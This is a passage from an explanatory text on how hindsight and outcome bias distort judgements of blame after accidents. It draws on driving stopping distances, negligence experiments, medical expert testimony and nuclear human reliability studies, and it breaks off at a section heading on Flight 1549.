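A bystander who wrongly thinks hard braking removes most of a driver's extra speed may conclude from a violent collision that the driver reacted late, when the driver reacted normally but was going too fast.

### Guessing distances

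Svenson's participants were too optimistic about braking, but British drivers were very pessimistic about stopping distances in a poll by the AA, a motoring organisation. *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (AA, 2026) reports the poll of 10,030 members, held in November 2025. The AA asked them for the typical thinking distance (how far the car travels while the driver reacts) and braking distance given in the Highway Code, the official guide for road users.

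| Speed | Thinking distance: average answer | Highway Code | Reaction time the answer implies | Braking distance: average answer | Highway Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 19 m | 6 m | 2.1 s | 25 m | 6 m |
| 30 mph | 25 m | 9 m | 1.9 s | 34 m | 14 m |
| 40 mph | 31 m | 12 m | 1.7 s | 44 m | 24 m |
| 50 mph | 37 m | 15 m | 1.7 s | 53 m | 38 m |
| 60 mph | 43 m | 18 m | 1.6 s | 62 m | 55 m |
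| 70 mph | 48 m | 21 m | 1.5 s | 72 m | 75 m |

The Code's thinking distances all imply a reaction time of 0.67 seconds. Taken literally, the members' answers imply that drivers take two or three times as long. The AA suggested that members might have been thinking of distractions such as phones and touchscreens.

The numbers don't fit that explanation very well. Someone who believed in a fixed reaction time, long or short, would give a thinking distance 3.5 times as long at 70 mph as at 20 mph. The members' answer was only 2.5 times as long. If members expect drivers to be more alert at higher speeds, that could explain their thinking distances, but not their braking distances, which also grow too little. Braking distance should grow with the square of speed, and in the Code it is about 12 times as long at 70 mph as at 20. In the members' answers it is less than three times as long, which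 would require brakes about four times as strong at 70 mph as at 20.

It seems more likely that members had a poor idea of what 6 or 12 metres looks like and added about the same amount for each extra 10 mph. The question was about what a book says, so some may have been trying to remember a table from their driving test. The AA gives only averages, which a few very large answers could have raised.

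The members' answers look more accurate when compared with measured behaviour than with the Code. The Code's reaction time of 0.67 seconds is slightly less than Green's estimate for a driver who expects to brake. If a surprised driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 70 mph needs about 122 metres to stop, using the Code's braking distance. The members' answer was 120 metres, compared with 96 in the Code. At 30 mph, the same calculation gives 34 metres, but the members' answer was 59, so they still greatly overestimated the distance at the speeds cars travel where most pedestrians are.

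The poll and Svenson's experiments are compatible, because drivers can overestimate how much room a car needs to stop at low speed and still underestimate how much more it needs at higher speeds. From 60 to 70 mph, the total stopping distance in the Code rises by 23 metres, while the members' total rises by only 15.

If the bystander is like these drivers, he might say when asked that a car needs 59 metres to stop from 30 mph. By that estimate, nobody could have stopped for a pedestrian 30 metres away, yet he is sure that any driver would have. He probably hasn't thought about the distance in metres and is remembering times when he braked and didn't hit anything.

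Pessimism about stopping distances doesn't necessarily make people careful. The AA found that a third of drivers don't know or don't follow the rule of staying two seconds behind the car in front.

### What a driver can see at night

These times matter only once the driver can see the pedestrian, and people are bad at judging when that is after dark. In one experiment, 20 people walked on the spot beside a closed road and pressed a button when they were confident that an approaching driver could recognise that someone was there. They overestimated how visible they were, and greatly underestimated how much reflective clothing would help. To measure the distance at which drivers actually recognise pedestrians, Carberry, Tyrrell and Wood (2003), in *On-Road Measures of the Nighttime Conspicuity of Pedestrians*, had 20 people drive around a closed circuit and report when they first recognised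 a pedestrian, while a video system recorded how far away the pedestrian was.

Pedestrians seem to take little account of headlights when judging how visible they are. When researchers secretly filtered a parked car's high beams, people's estimates of the distance at which its driver would recognise them stayed the same, even with up to 97% of the light blocked. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why ‘Batman’ Met a Tragic Death on the Highway* reports that drivers could not see someone in a safety vest until they were about 40 metres away. A driver with a response time of 1.5 seconds and the van's brakes could stop within that distance only from about 34 mph or less.

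Training can help. In another experiment, people who had heard a lecture on the subject several weeks earlier overestimated their visibility less.

These are mistakes about one's own visibility, but a bystander judging someone else's has a similar problem. He may be standing a few metres from the pedestrian, under a street lamp, with eyes adjusted to the dusk. The driver had to spot her from much further away, through a windscreen and perhaps against the glare of oncoming headlights. If she became visible only at 20 metres, a driver who took one second to respond would have hit her at about 21 mph.

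## How much does knowing the outcome change the judgement?

Almost everyone who judges the van's driver already knows that the van hit the pedestrian. Knowing the outcome usually has a modest effect on how likely people think it was, but that can be enough to reverse a verdict. Part of the effect may be reasonable, because a crash is evidence about how dangerous the street was.

### Fischhoff's experiments

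The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, in a paper that a healthcare journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence saying how the event ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of them read something false.

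These are the average answers of the English-speaking students who read about the Gurkhas:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In all 24, students gave an ending a higher probability if they thought it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The increase in odds was greatest for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand, as most accidents do.

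The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who read that the British won gave more weight to the caution British officers had learned after early defeats. People investigating a crash may pick out warning signs in the same way.

In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and then tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, so trying to ignore the ending barely helped. In a third, 94 students guessed what other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. Of the three experiments, the third is closest to the bystander's position, since he is also judging what someone else could have foreseen.

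People also misremember their own predictions. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the visits, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A local resident who says "I always knew someone would get hit on this street" may therefore be sincerely misremembering what they expected.

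*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes this kind of false memory ("I said it would happen") from the beliefs that the event was inevitable ("it had to happen") and that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). In the van example, someone who thinks the collision was foreseeable will probably blame the driver for not slowing down, but someone who thinks it was inevitable should doubt that any driver could have stopped.

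### The size of the effect

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of *r* = .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. Knowing the outcome therefore explained about 3% of the variation in people's judgements (.17 squared).

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = .39, with a margin of error from .36 to .42. Here *d* is the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't.

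The two results nearly agree, although the first sounds much weaker. For two groups of equal size, an *r* of .17 is equivalent to a *d* of about .35.

Both reviews found that the effect was larger for almanac-style general-knowledge questions. Guilbault and colleagues found that it was smaller for real events and case histories, and smaller for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. A fatal crash is both real and bad, so the average may overstate the effect on people who judge one. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that the effect varied with familiarity with the task. They estimated that hindsight bias would change nobody's decision in some conditions, and the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people in others.

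Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it closely with 890 people and found a fairly large effect, averaging *d* = .60. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was *d* = .12.

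The Brazilian study was about half the size and apparently used materials adapted for local readers. It also measured symptoms of depression, which were unrelated to the bias. A sample of 431 should normally be large enough to detect an effect as large as Chen and colleagues found, so chance is not a very convincing explanation, but neither study can show whether language or culture was responsible. An online list of replications includes another failure from 2024 under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. That study also dealt with depressive symptoms, and its result is reported in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent of the Brazilian study. The two large reviews are better evidence that the bias exists than any one repetition of the Gurkha story, though they may exaggerate its size if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Only 12 of the 95 studies in the later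 review were unpublished.

### From an estimate to a verdict

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight could change a negligence verdict. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. If ice or a loose boat got stuck under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

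The evidence suggested a risk near that figure. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector recalled four or five in 40 years.

Twenty-five of the students heard the evidence in a planning meeting and had to decide whether to hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence in a trial. In their version, the city had decided against an operator, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

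In the planning group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of people in the trial groups held the city liable for not hiring the operator. Most people who knew about the flood therefore thought the city had been careless to make the same choice as three quarters of the planning group.

The judge also warned about half of the trial participants that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and told them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The warning made no real difference. Of those who heard it, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who did not.

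With so few participants, the true gap between planning and trial could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Unlike a planning meeting, a trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. We also can't tell from the gap which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people might underestimate dangers that haven't yet happened, which they call a foresight bias.

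The students' probability estimates changed much less than their verdicts. The published figures imply that the average estimate was about 9% in the planning group and 13% in the trial groups, on either side of the 10% threshold.

Suppose people's estimates follow a bell curve, and knowing the outcome raises all of them by 0.39 standard deviations, the average effect in the later review. If 50% of people would have required a precaution beforehand, 65% will say afterwards that it was necessary. If 24% would have required it, about 38% will. But if the evidence was so clear that only 1% would have required it, fewer than 3% will. Hindsight therefore matters most in close cases, which are probably also the most likely to end up in court. The gap in the drawbridge experiment was larger than this calculation predicts. Producing it would take an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations.

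### When a good decision turns out badly

Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in five studies. Students read about medical decisions and gambles, along with all the relevant information the decision-maker had. When a decision turned out well, the students rated the thinking behind it as better and the decision-maker as more competent. They were also more willing to let that person decide for them.

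The first of these studies had only 20 participants, who each judged 15 medical cases. Some of the cases were identical except for the result. Almost half of the participants gave a higher rating to the decision that turned out well, and most of the others rated the two equally.

Aiyer and colleagues found a larger effect when they repeated the study with many more people and showed each person only one outcome. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The outcome influenced even people who said it should not count (*d* = .64, though the true figure could be from about .2 to 1.1). People who judge a real accident also see only one outcome, so the larger figures are probably a better estimate of the effect on them.

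The outcome also affected whether these people thought most others would have gone ahead with the operation. So knowing about a crash may distort a bystander's idea of what other drivers would have done, as well as his opinion of the driver.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2022) reports ten experiments, with 2,043 people, on why a bad outcome increases blame. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low. Others read that an unexpected storm flooded the houses and killed a worker and his two children. Compared with the first group, the second group thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer was more negligent and more to blame.

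The difference was much smaller when the same people judged both versions. This suggests that most people don't think the outcome should matter once they notice that nothing else has changed. Punishment was an exception. People wanted to punish the farmer more when someone died, and the higher estimates of risk and negligence accounted for only about a third of this increase. They may believe that punishment should depend partly on the harm done.

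### Animations and slow motion

Lawyers sometimes show a jury a computer animation of a crash. In *The Propensity Effect* (2006), Neal Roese and colleagues compared animations of traffic accidents with written descriptions and diagrams. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animations.

They also found a case where the bias reversed. When people judged an animated accident at a point close to the collision, those who didn't know the outcome thought a crash was more likely than those who knew it. The researchers called this the propensity effect, because moving cars can seem to be heading for an obvious result.

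This makes it harder to use video to test what people would have expected without hindsight. If the clip ends as the pedestrian steps off the kerb, viewers may think a collision is almost certain. If it ends at the corner, they won't see what might have warned the driver.

Slow motion can mislead people in another way. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse reported in 2016 that people who watched a shooting or a violent football tackle in slow motion thought it was more deliberate than people who watched at normal speed. This was partly because the person seemed to have had more time to act, even when viewers knew how long the event had really taken. Showing the footage at both speeds reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These experiments tested judgements about intention, not braking, but a false impression of extra time could easily affect judgements of a driver who had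 only 1.3 seconds to respond.

### When the accident is evidence

A juror can reasonably think a flood was more likely after hearing that one happened. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If two of the first four balls drawn are red and two are blue, the chance that the next one is blue seems to be 50%. If the next one is blue, it's reasonable to think the chance was a little higher than 50% all along.

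In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) extended this argument to what other people knew. A jury rarely learns everything a defendant knew. An accident makes it more likely that the risk was high and, if the defendant was well placed to judge the risk, that the defendant had seen signs of it. Sanchirico thought this might explain part of the drawbridge result, because the city had operated the bridge for months and could have known more about it than the students. Doctors in the medical stories might likewise have known things about their patients that the stories left out.

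To see how much revision is justified, suppose a juror initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the yearly flood risk is 5% and a 40% chance that it is 15%. Her overall estimate is 9%. A flood is three times as likely if the risk is 15%, so after one flood the probability of the higher risk becomes

(0.4 × 0.15) / (0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.09 ≈ 67%

and her overall estimate rises to about 11.7%.

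This 2.7-point increase in the estimated risk is justified. But if someone asks what she would have said before the flood, the right answer is still 9%, and any higher figure is hindsight bias.

What the city knew is a separate matter. Suppose its engineers had studied the river, and such studies identify the correct level of risk 80% of the time. Before the flood, the juror should have thought there was a 44% chance that the study pointed to the higher risk. After it, she should raise that to 60%. In Sanchirico's own example, which uses coloured balls, the corresponding figure rises from 50% to 62.5%. But if the juror has read the study, she learns nothing more about its findings from the flood.

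The students' average estimate rose from about 9% to 13%. If they reasoned like this juror, around 70% of the increase would be justified as an estimate of the real risk. But the judge had asked them for the probability given the information available at the time, and the increase is justified as an answer to that question only if the students thought the city knew more than they did.

The objection is weaker against Fischhoff's second experiment, which asked students what they themselves would have thought. Sanchirico accepts that using the outcome to answer that question is irrational.

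Hindsight bias may partly be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people who learned new facts misremembered their old estimates but made better estimates about things they hadn't yet judged. Roese and Vohs suggest using hindsight for decisions about the future but not for judgements about the past. A doctor who finds a tumour on a new X-ray should use that finding to treat the patient, but that doesn't mean another doctor should have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray.

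If the bystander treats the crash as evidence, he should usually become less sure that any driver would have stopped. Suppose he thinks the scene was equally likely to be an easy one, in which 90% of attentive drivers would stop, or a hard one, in which 40% would. Before learning what happened, he should expect 65% of attentive drivers to stop. If an attentive driver then hits the pedestrian, the scene was probably a hard one, and his estimate should fall to about 47%. It should fall less if the driver may have been distracted, or if a computer was driving, since a computer may fail in scenes that people find easy.

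### What reduces the effect

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to work. Fischhoff reached this conclusion in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), and the judge's warning in the drawbridge trial is an example. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier experiments in which researchers told people to try harder or rewarded them for unbiased answers, also without success. In the review by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. But that comparison covers many methods, so it could hide a few that work.

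More specific tasks have had some success. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff told people the result of a scientific experiment and asked them to explain how it could have come out the other way. This reduced hindsight bias but didn't eliminate it. Kamin and Rachlinski noted that people in the successful studies had to state their reasons or list supporting facts, while the jurors in their own study only had to imagine other outcomes. They suggested a verdict form that would require jurors to write down the alternatives.

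It may also help to ask people how likely they think the outcome was before asking how likely it would have seemed without knowing what happened. In an experiment described in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When the researchers then asked for a foresight judgement, they lowered their average to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students, who did much worse, answered only the second kind of question. People may find it easier to leave out what they know now if they have already had a chance to use it.

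Kneer and Skoczeń compared three remedies. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to consider other outcomes. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened helped most. Courts sometimes do this, but the expert usually knows about the accident too, and a biased expert could mislead the whole jury.

Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to completely remove the effect of knowing the outcome, but it would be very hard to do, because jurors can guess from the trial itself that something went wrong.

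Sanchirico warned that correcting hindsight bias could make verdicts less accurate. If jurors pay too little attention to what an accident shows about the defendant's knowledge, the bias may partly offset that mistake.

An accident investigator has more freedom than a court and can show the scene to a foresight group, people who haven't heard about the crash, and ask what they expect to happen next. Mixing in scenes where nothing went wrong would be sensible, since people who see only one clip of a van and a pedestrian will probably guess why they are watching it.

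## Are professionals more accurate than lay people?

Investigators who can't assemble a foresight group usually ask an expert, as do courts, which reasonably assume that an experienced doctor knows what a competent colleague would have done. Experts do know more than lay people about what is possible and what counts as good practice. But when researchers compared doctors' claims about their colleagues with medical records, the claims were much too flattering. Knowing the outcome has also swayed several groups of professionals, much as it swayed Fischhoff's students.

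### Judges, anaesthetists and radiologists

In a study published in 2016, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges, who were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience. Some of the judges, chosen at random, read that the case had ended in harm. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, these judges thought the harm had been more foreseeable than the other judges did, and were therefore more likely to find the defendant negligent.

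The judges who knew the outcome greatly overestimated how well they would have foreseen the harm, compared with how well the other judges actually foresaw it. They then seem to have expected the same foresight from the defendant. A bystander makes the same mistake by thinking "I would have stopped" and concluding that any driver would have.

The two groups did not differ significantly, however, when the judges rated how foreseeable it was that some kind of harm would occur. The researchers suspect that the groups were thinking of different harms, since only one group knew what had happened. Earlier studies of judges had mixed results, so it would be too strong to say that judges in general are as biased as jurors.

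The evidence about anaesthetists is clearer. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who each saw only one version of any case, to judge whether the care had been appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by about 30 percentage points.

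These reviewers were judging their own specialty, and both versions gave them the same information about the care. A permanent injury may be slightly better evidence of a mistake than a temporary one, for the reasons Sanchirico gave, but it's hard to believe it justifies a 30-point change when the reviewers could read what the anaesthetist had done.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still share this bias. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists who reviewed 48 accidents agreed about the appropriateness of care far more than they would have by chance, so they weren't guessing. But if every reviewer reads that the patient died, they may all judge the care more strictly, and their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy.

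Hindsight is unusually easy to study in radiology because someone else can reread the original image. In a lung cancer screening programme at the Mayo Clinic, reviewers who knew where a tumour had eventually appeared could find about 90% of the cancers in the outer parts of the lung on earlier X-rays, which could make the original radiologists seem careless. In 1993, Jennifer Harvey and colleagues compared readings of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists found signs of cancer in about 75% of these mammograms when they knew about the later diagnosis, but in only about 41% when they didn't.

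Roughly a third of the mammograms showed something that a radiologist could see but probably would not have reported without being told. In the 41% of cases where a fresh reader did find something, a patient who says that another radiologist would have spotted her tumour may be right. That figure could be a little high as an estimate of everyday performance, since people reading images for a study may take more care than they would in routine work.

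### What doctors think other doctors do

Expert witnesses in malpractice cases often have to say what doctors ordinarily do, which can be checked against hospital records. Meadow and Sunstein (2001), in *Statistics, Not Experts*, tested such claims for bacterial meningitis in children, which doctors treat with antibiotics as quickly as they can. Specialists at a national meeting estimated the median time between a child's arrival in their own emergency room and the first dose. The median estimate was 46 minutes among 54 emergency specialists and 80 minutes among 23 infectious disease specialists.

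In 93 actual cases at two Chicago university hospitals, the median time was 120 minutes. Another 200 cases from South Carolina and California had medians of 114 to 126 minutes. A doctor who took 90 minutes would have been faster than usual, but an emergency specialist might sincerely have testified that this was nearly twice as long as normal.

The specialists came from many hospitals, which the researchers didn't time, so some of the estimates may have been right locally, but it seems unlikely that most were, because the records from three states agree closely. The emergency specialists presumably had the most direct experience of these children, yet their estimates were further from the measured times than the infection specialists' were. Perhaps they remembered how long it took after they saw the child and forgot the wait before that. If so, they made the same mistake as an expert who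 measures a driver's reaction time from the wrong moment.

Meadow and Sunstein described this evidence as suggestive. Two years later, they and another doctor published a larger study, *Statistics, Not Memories* (Sunstein, Meadow and Bell, 2003). It looked at steroids given to women in premature labour to help the baby's lungs, a treatment that was uncommon in 1985 and routine by 2000. The researchers asked 302 American obstetricians what share of their colleagues had used it in each of four years and whether they had used it themselves, then compared the answers with published records covering 92,169 infants.

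| Year | Mothers who received steroids, from published records | Obstetricians' estimate of colleagues using them | Obstetricians who said they used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 8% | 31% | 68% |
| 1990 | 20% | 56% | 88% |
| 1995 | 52% | 78% | 99% |
| 2000 | 72% | 92% | 100% |

The obstetricians knew that the treatment had become more common and ranked the four years correctly, but they overestimated how common it was in every year, by 20 to 36 percentage points. The experiments on change blindness and braking also found good rankings but inaccurate estimates of the levels.

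The comparison is imperfect because the records count mothers while the survey counts doctors, and a doctor who believes in steroids can't always give them to a woman who arrives minutes before the birth. Only about 30% of the obstetricians who received the survey replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. But the last two columns are still hard to reconcile. If these doctors were typical of the profession, either their estimate that 31% of their colleagues used steroids in 1985 was far too low, or many of the 68% who said they used steroids themselves were misremembering.

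Sunstein and colleagues imagined a lawsuit over a baby born in the early 1990s whose mother had not received steroids. One expert testifies from experience that giving them was standard. The other cites published figures showing that 20% of mothers received them. The second expert is right about what most obstetricians would have done.

What other professionals would have done may not decide the case. In most American injury cases, following the custom of your trade is evidence that you were careful but doesn't prove it. Medicine has traditionally been an exception in many states, where doctors in effect set their own standard. Peters (2024), a law professor who advised on its drafting, defends a new definition that asks for "competent" care instead. Under a standard like that, a jury could accept that 80% of obstetricians would have done the same and still ask whether they should have.

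### Asking the peers

The substitution test, which the Irish health service's guide uses to help decide whether to blame someone, depends on this kind of knowledge. The test is also common in other industries. Network Rail's *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart*, written for investigators on Britain's railways, makes it the third of four tests, after deliberate harm and foresight and before the person's history.

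The wording of the question put to peers varies. In the Irish guide, the question is whether peers *would* behave in the same way. In a version for aircraft maintenance, which Cromie reproduces in *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, peers are asked whether they *could* possibly have made "the same or a similar error", and blame is considered inappropriate if they answer yes. If one mechanic in ten would make a particular mistake, honest and perfectly informed peers should excuse it under the second wording but probably not under the first. Two investigators using different wordings could therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they agreed about how mechanics would behave.

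Peers are not perfectly informed. An obstetrician who withheld steroids in 1985 was doing what obstetricians did in about 92% of recorded cases. Yet a panel drawn from the doctors in the survey would probably have faulted him, since two thirds of those doctors remembered giving steroids. The students in the change blindness experiment would have judged each other just as unfairly, since most of them expected to notice changes that most of the searchers missed.

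There is little evidence on whether investigators who apply the substitution test agree with one another. The closest is research on aircraft maintenance staff by Sam Cromie of Trinity College Dublin, who published a paper on the subject with Bott in 2016. Cromie's presentation describes how staff at one company chose a punishment, from nothing to dismissal, for workers in short stories. In one story, a junior technician uses an unapproved tool and damages a part, which costs the company $200,000. A longer version adds that the only approved tool was in use elsewhere, that the technician had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved one, and that his manager had told him to finish the job before the manager returned.

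Cromie found that staff reasoned broadly as the company's safety policy intended, but started from different levels of severity. Staff in Europe, managers and long-serving employees were more lenient, while staff in North America, operational workers and newer employees were harsher. They were choosing punishments, not judging what a colleague would have done, so the study doesn't measure agreement on the substitution test itself. But it raises doubts about the test's assumption that people who do the job will be fairer to someone than management would be, since operational staff at this company were harsher than managers.

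A few peers in a meeting room can't tell how common a mistake is, but a random sample of peers might give a better estimate. Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005) tried this in a real lawsuit, described in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases*. A 35-year-old woman went into hospital with severe abdominal pain and died of a perforated ulcer after her doctor treated her for gastroenteritis and constipation. The researchers sent a summary of her records to 20 randomly chosen doctors from smaller communities in Iowa, each offered $50, and to 16 academic family physicians.

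Eighteen of the 20 community doctors replied. Sixteen of them rated the care as below standard, as did all of the academics. Every respondent would have ordered a CT scan, asked for a surgeon's opinion, or both. The defendant had done neither when he admitted the patient. After seeing the results, the defence offered to negotiate a settlement, which is extremely rare so early in a case. With only 18 answers, the true share of such doctors who would criticise the care could be from about 65% to 99%, a clear majority even at the low end.

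The design dealt with hindsight fairly well. The doctors gave their diagnosis and chose their tests after reading only what was known on admission, and the summary never mentioned the patient's death. But they knew that the case was real and that the study concerned malpractice, and those who rated the care had read about her decline. The summary may also have helped the doctors, because the facts most likely to matter had already been picked out, somewhat as arrows pointed to the changes in the students' pictures. The doctor on the ward had to pick out those facts himself.

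A survey like this also records what doctors say they would do. The steroid study suggests that those answers may describe better care than doctors actually give, though doctors in that study were recalling their habits many years later, when everyone knew that the treatment worked.

In earlier surveys, Iowa doctors said whether they would have referred a patient to a specialist. Their answers shifted a lot when the patient's symptoms were changed, but hardly at all when the outcome was changed. This is much more encouraging than the anaesthetists' ratings. Doctors may find it easier to set an outcome aside when deciding what to do for a patient than when judging someone else's care.

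The same surveys cast doubt on expert witnesses. In every case, at least 65% of the primary care doctors disagreed with one expert's testimony. Lawyers choose witnesses who support their side, so some of this disagreement reflects selection rather than honest error. But Graber and colleagues also report that 64% of the community doctors with unorthodox views believed those views were mainstream, so a witness can sincerely claim that "any competent doctor" would do something that only a minority would do.

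### Predicting failures in a control room

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations predict human mistakes using human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often operators will fail at a particular task. An analyst describes the task, considers what could make it harder, such as stress, confusing instruments or a lack of time, and estimates the probability of failure.

In many of these methods, the analyst starts from a basic failure rate and multiplies it to account for the conditions. Suppose the basic rate of failing to diagnose a fault is 1%. An analyst who thinks the crew will barely have enough time might multiply by ten, and if she also expects high stress, she might multiply by two, which gives 20%. A colleague who expects the same stress but thinks there is plenty of time leaves out the tenfold increase and gets 2%. Both have followed the method correctly,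 so a formula reduces personal judgement but doesn't remove it.

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, from the American nuclear regulator (NRC), compared such predictions with what real crews did. Organisations from ten countries took part. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway, in which either a steam generator tube burst or the feedwater supply failed. Each accident had a textbook version and a more complicated one. Teams of analysts using different methods predicted how likely crews were to fail at nine specified actions in the burst-tube accidents and six in the feedwater accidents.

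The methods were generally better at identifying which actions would be difficult than at estimating the probability of failure, and they tended to underestimate that probability for the hardest actions. The specialists who applied them had studied the task in advance and didn't know the results, so hindsight can't explain the underestimates.

Fourteen crews are enough to show that an action is very hard, but not that it is very easy. If all 14 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19%, because 14 crews with that failure rate would all succeed about one time in 20. The result would therefore fit both a prediction of one failure in 1,000 and a prediction of one in 20. Safety calculations for power stations often depend on such small probabilities, and simulator results can support them only indirectly, by showing that the analyst understands what makes a task hard.

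In the first study, it was hard to tell whether errors came from the method or the analyst, so a later study in the United States had several teams apply each method to the same scenarios. According to the NRC, this showed which parts of the methods analysts apply differently and how that can lead to different results. Teams using the same method often reached noticeably different probabilities. A single analyst's estimate of what a crew would have done therefore depends partly on who did the analysis.

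### Which experience helps?

Length of experience seems to matter less than people expect. The review of hindsight bias by Guilbault and colleagues found no effect of expertise, but later studies have found that expertise reduces the bias in some cases and increases it in others.

In the most hopeful recent result, professionals who assess criminals showed no clear hindsight bias. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists to rate, from 0 to 100, the risk that a man who had killed his mother would offend again after his release. Students who read that he later committed a violent offence rated the risk at 78 on average, compared with 57 among those who didn't know. The professionals' averages were 50 and 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

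Weber and colleagues suggest that forensic experts resist the bias because lawyers, judges and colleagues regularly challenge their assessments. Consistent with this, an earlier study found less hindsight bias in psychiatrists with forensic training than in other psychiatrists. But Weber's groups were small. The figures are compatible with an effect on the professionals of anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 20-point rise, so they don't firmly establish that the professionals were less biased than the students. The students also did much better (64 on average) when the researchers told them to ignore the later offence because nobody could have known about it. This is surprising because similar instructions have worked badly elsewhere, and it needs repeating because that group had only 16 students.

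Feedback probably has to be recorded to be of much use. Golfers get immediate, clear feedback on whether a putt has gone in, yet Sunstein and colleagues cite a survey in which golfers claimed to hole 75% of their putts from six feet, when observers counted 55%. The emergency doctors had treated real children and could have looked up how long it took, but they apparently relied on memory.

Blinding is more promising when the bias comes from knowing the outcome. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving an expert witness in a malpractice case only the information that the defendant had at the time. German judges can't work this way, because the law requires them to establish that harm occurred and that the defendant could have foreseen it. The method would also fail in a well-known case, because witnesses would already know the outcome. But it looks practical for most hospital accidents. For example,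 a radiologist could read the old scan in a batch of others without knowing which patient was suing.

Blinding would not have helped the meningitis specialists, though, because their question described a child's symptoms and gave no outcome. They were still wrong by 40 minutes or more. A witness like that needs the hospital's records, and once the jury has those records, it's less clear what the witness's recollection adds.

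## What happened when the alternative was tested after a real accident?

Hospital records can show what doctors usually do, but not what another doctor would have done for a particular patient. After an accident, investigators can sometimes get closer to an answer by repeating the flight in a simulator, as they did after a jet landed on the Hudson River in 2009, or by returning to the road with the same car, as they did after a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Boeing tested its assumptions about how pilots would respond before the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which then revealed gaps in those tests.

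### Could Flight 1549 have reached a runway?

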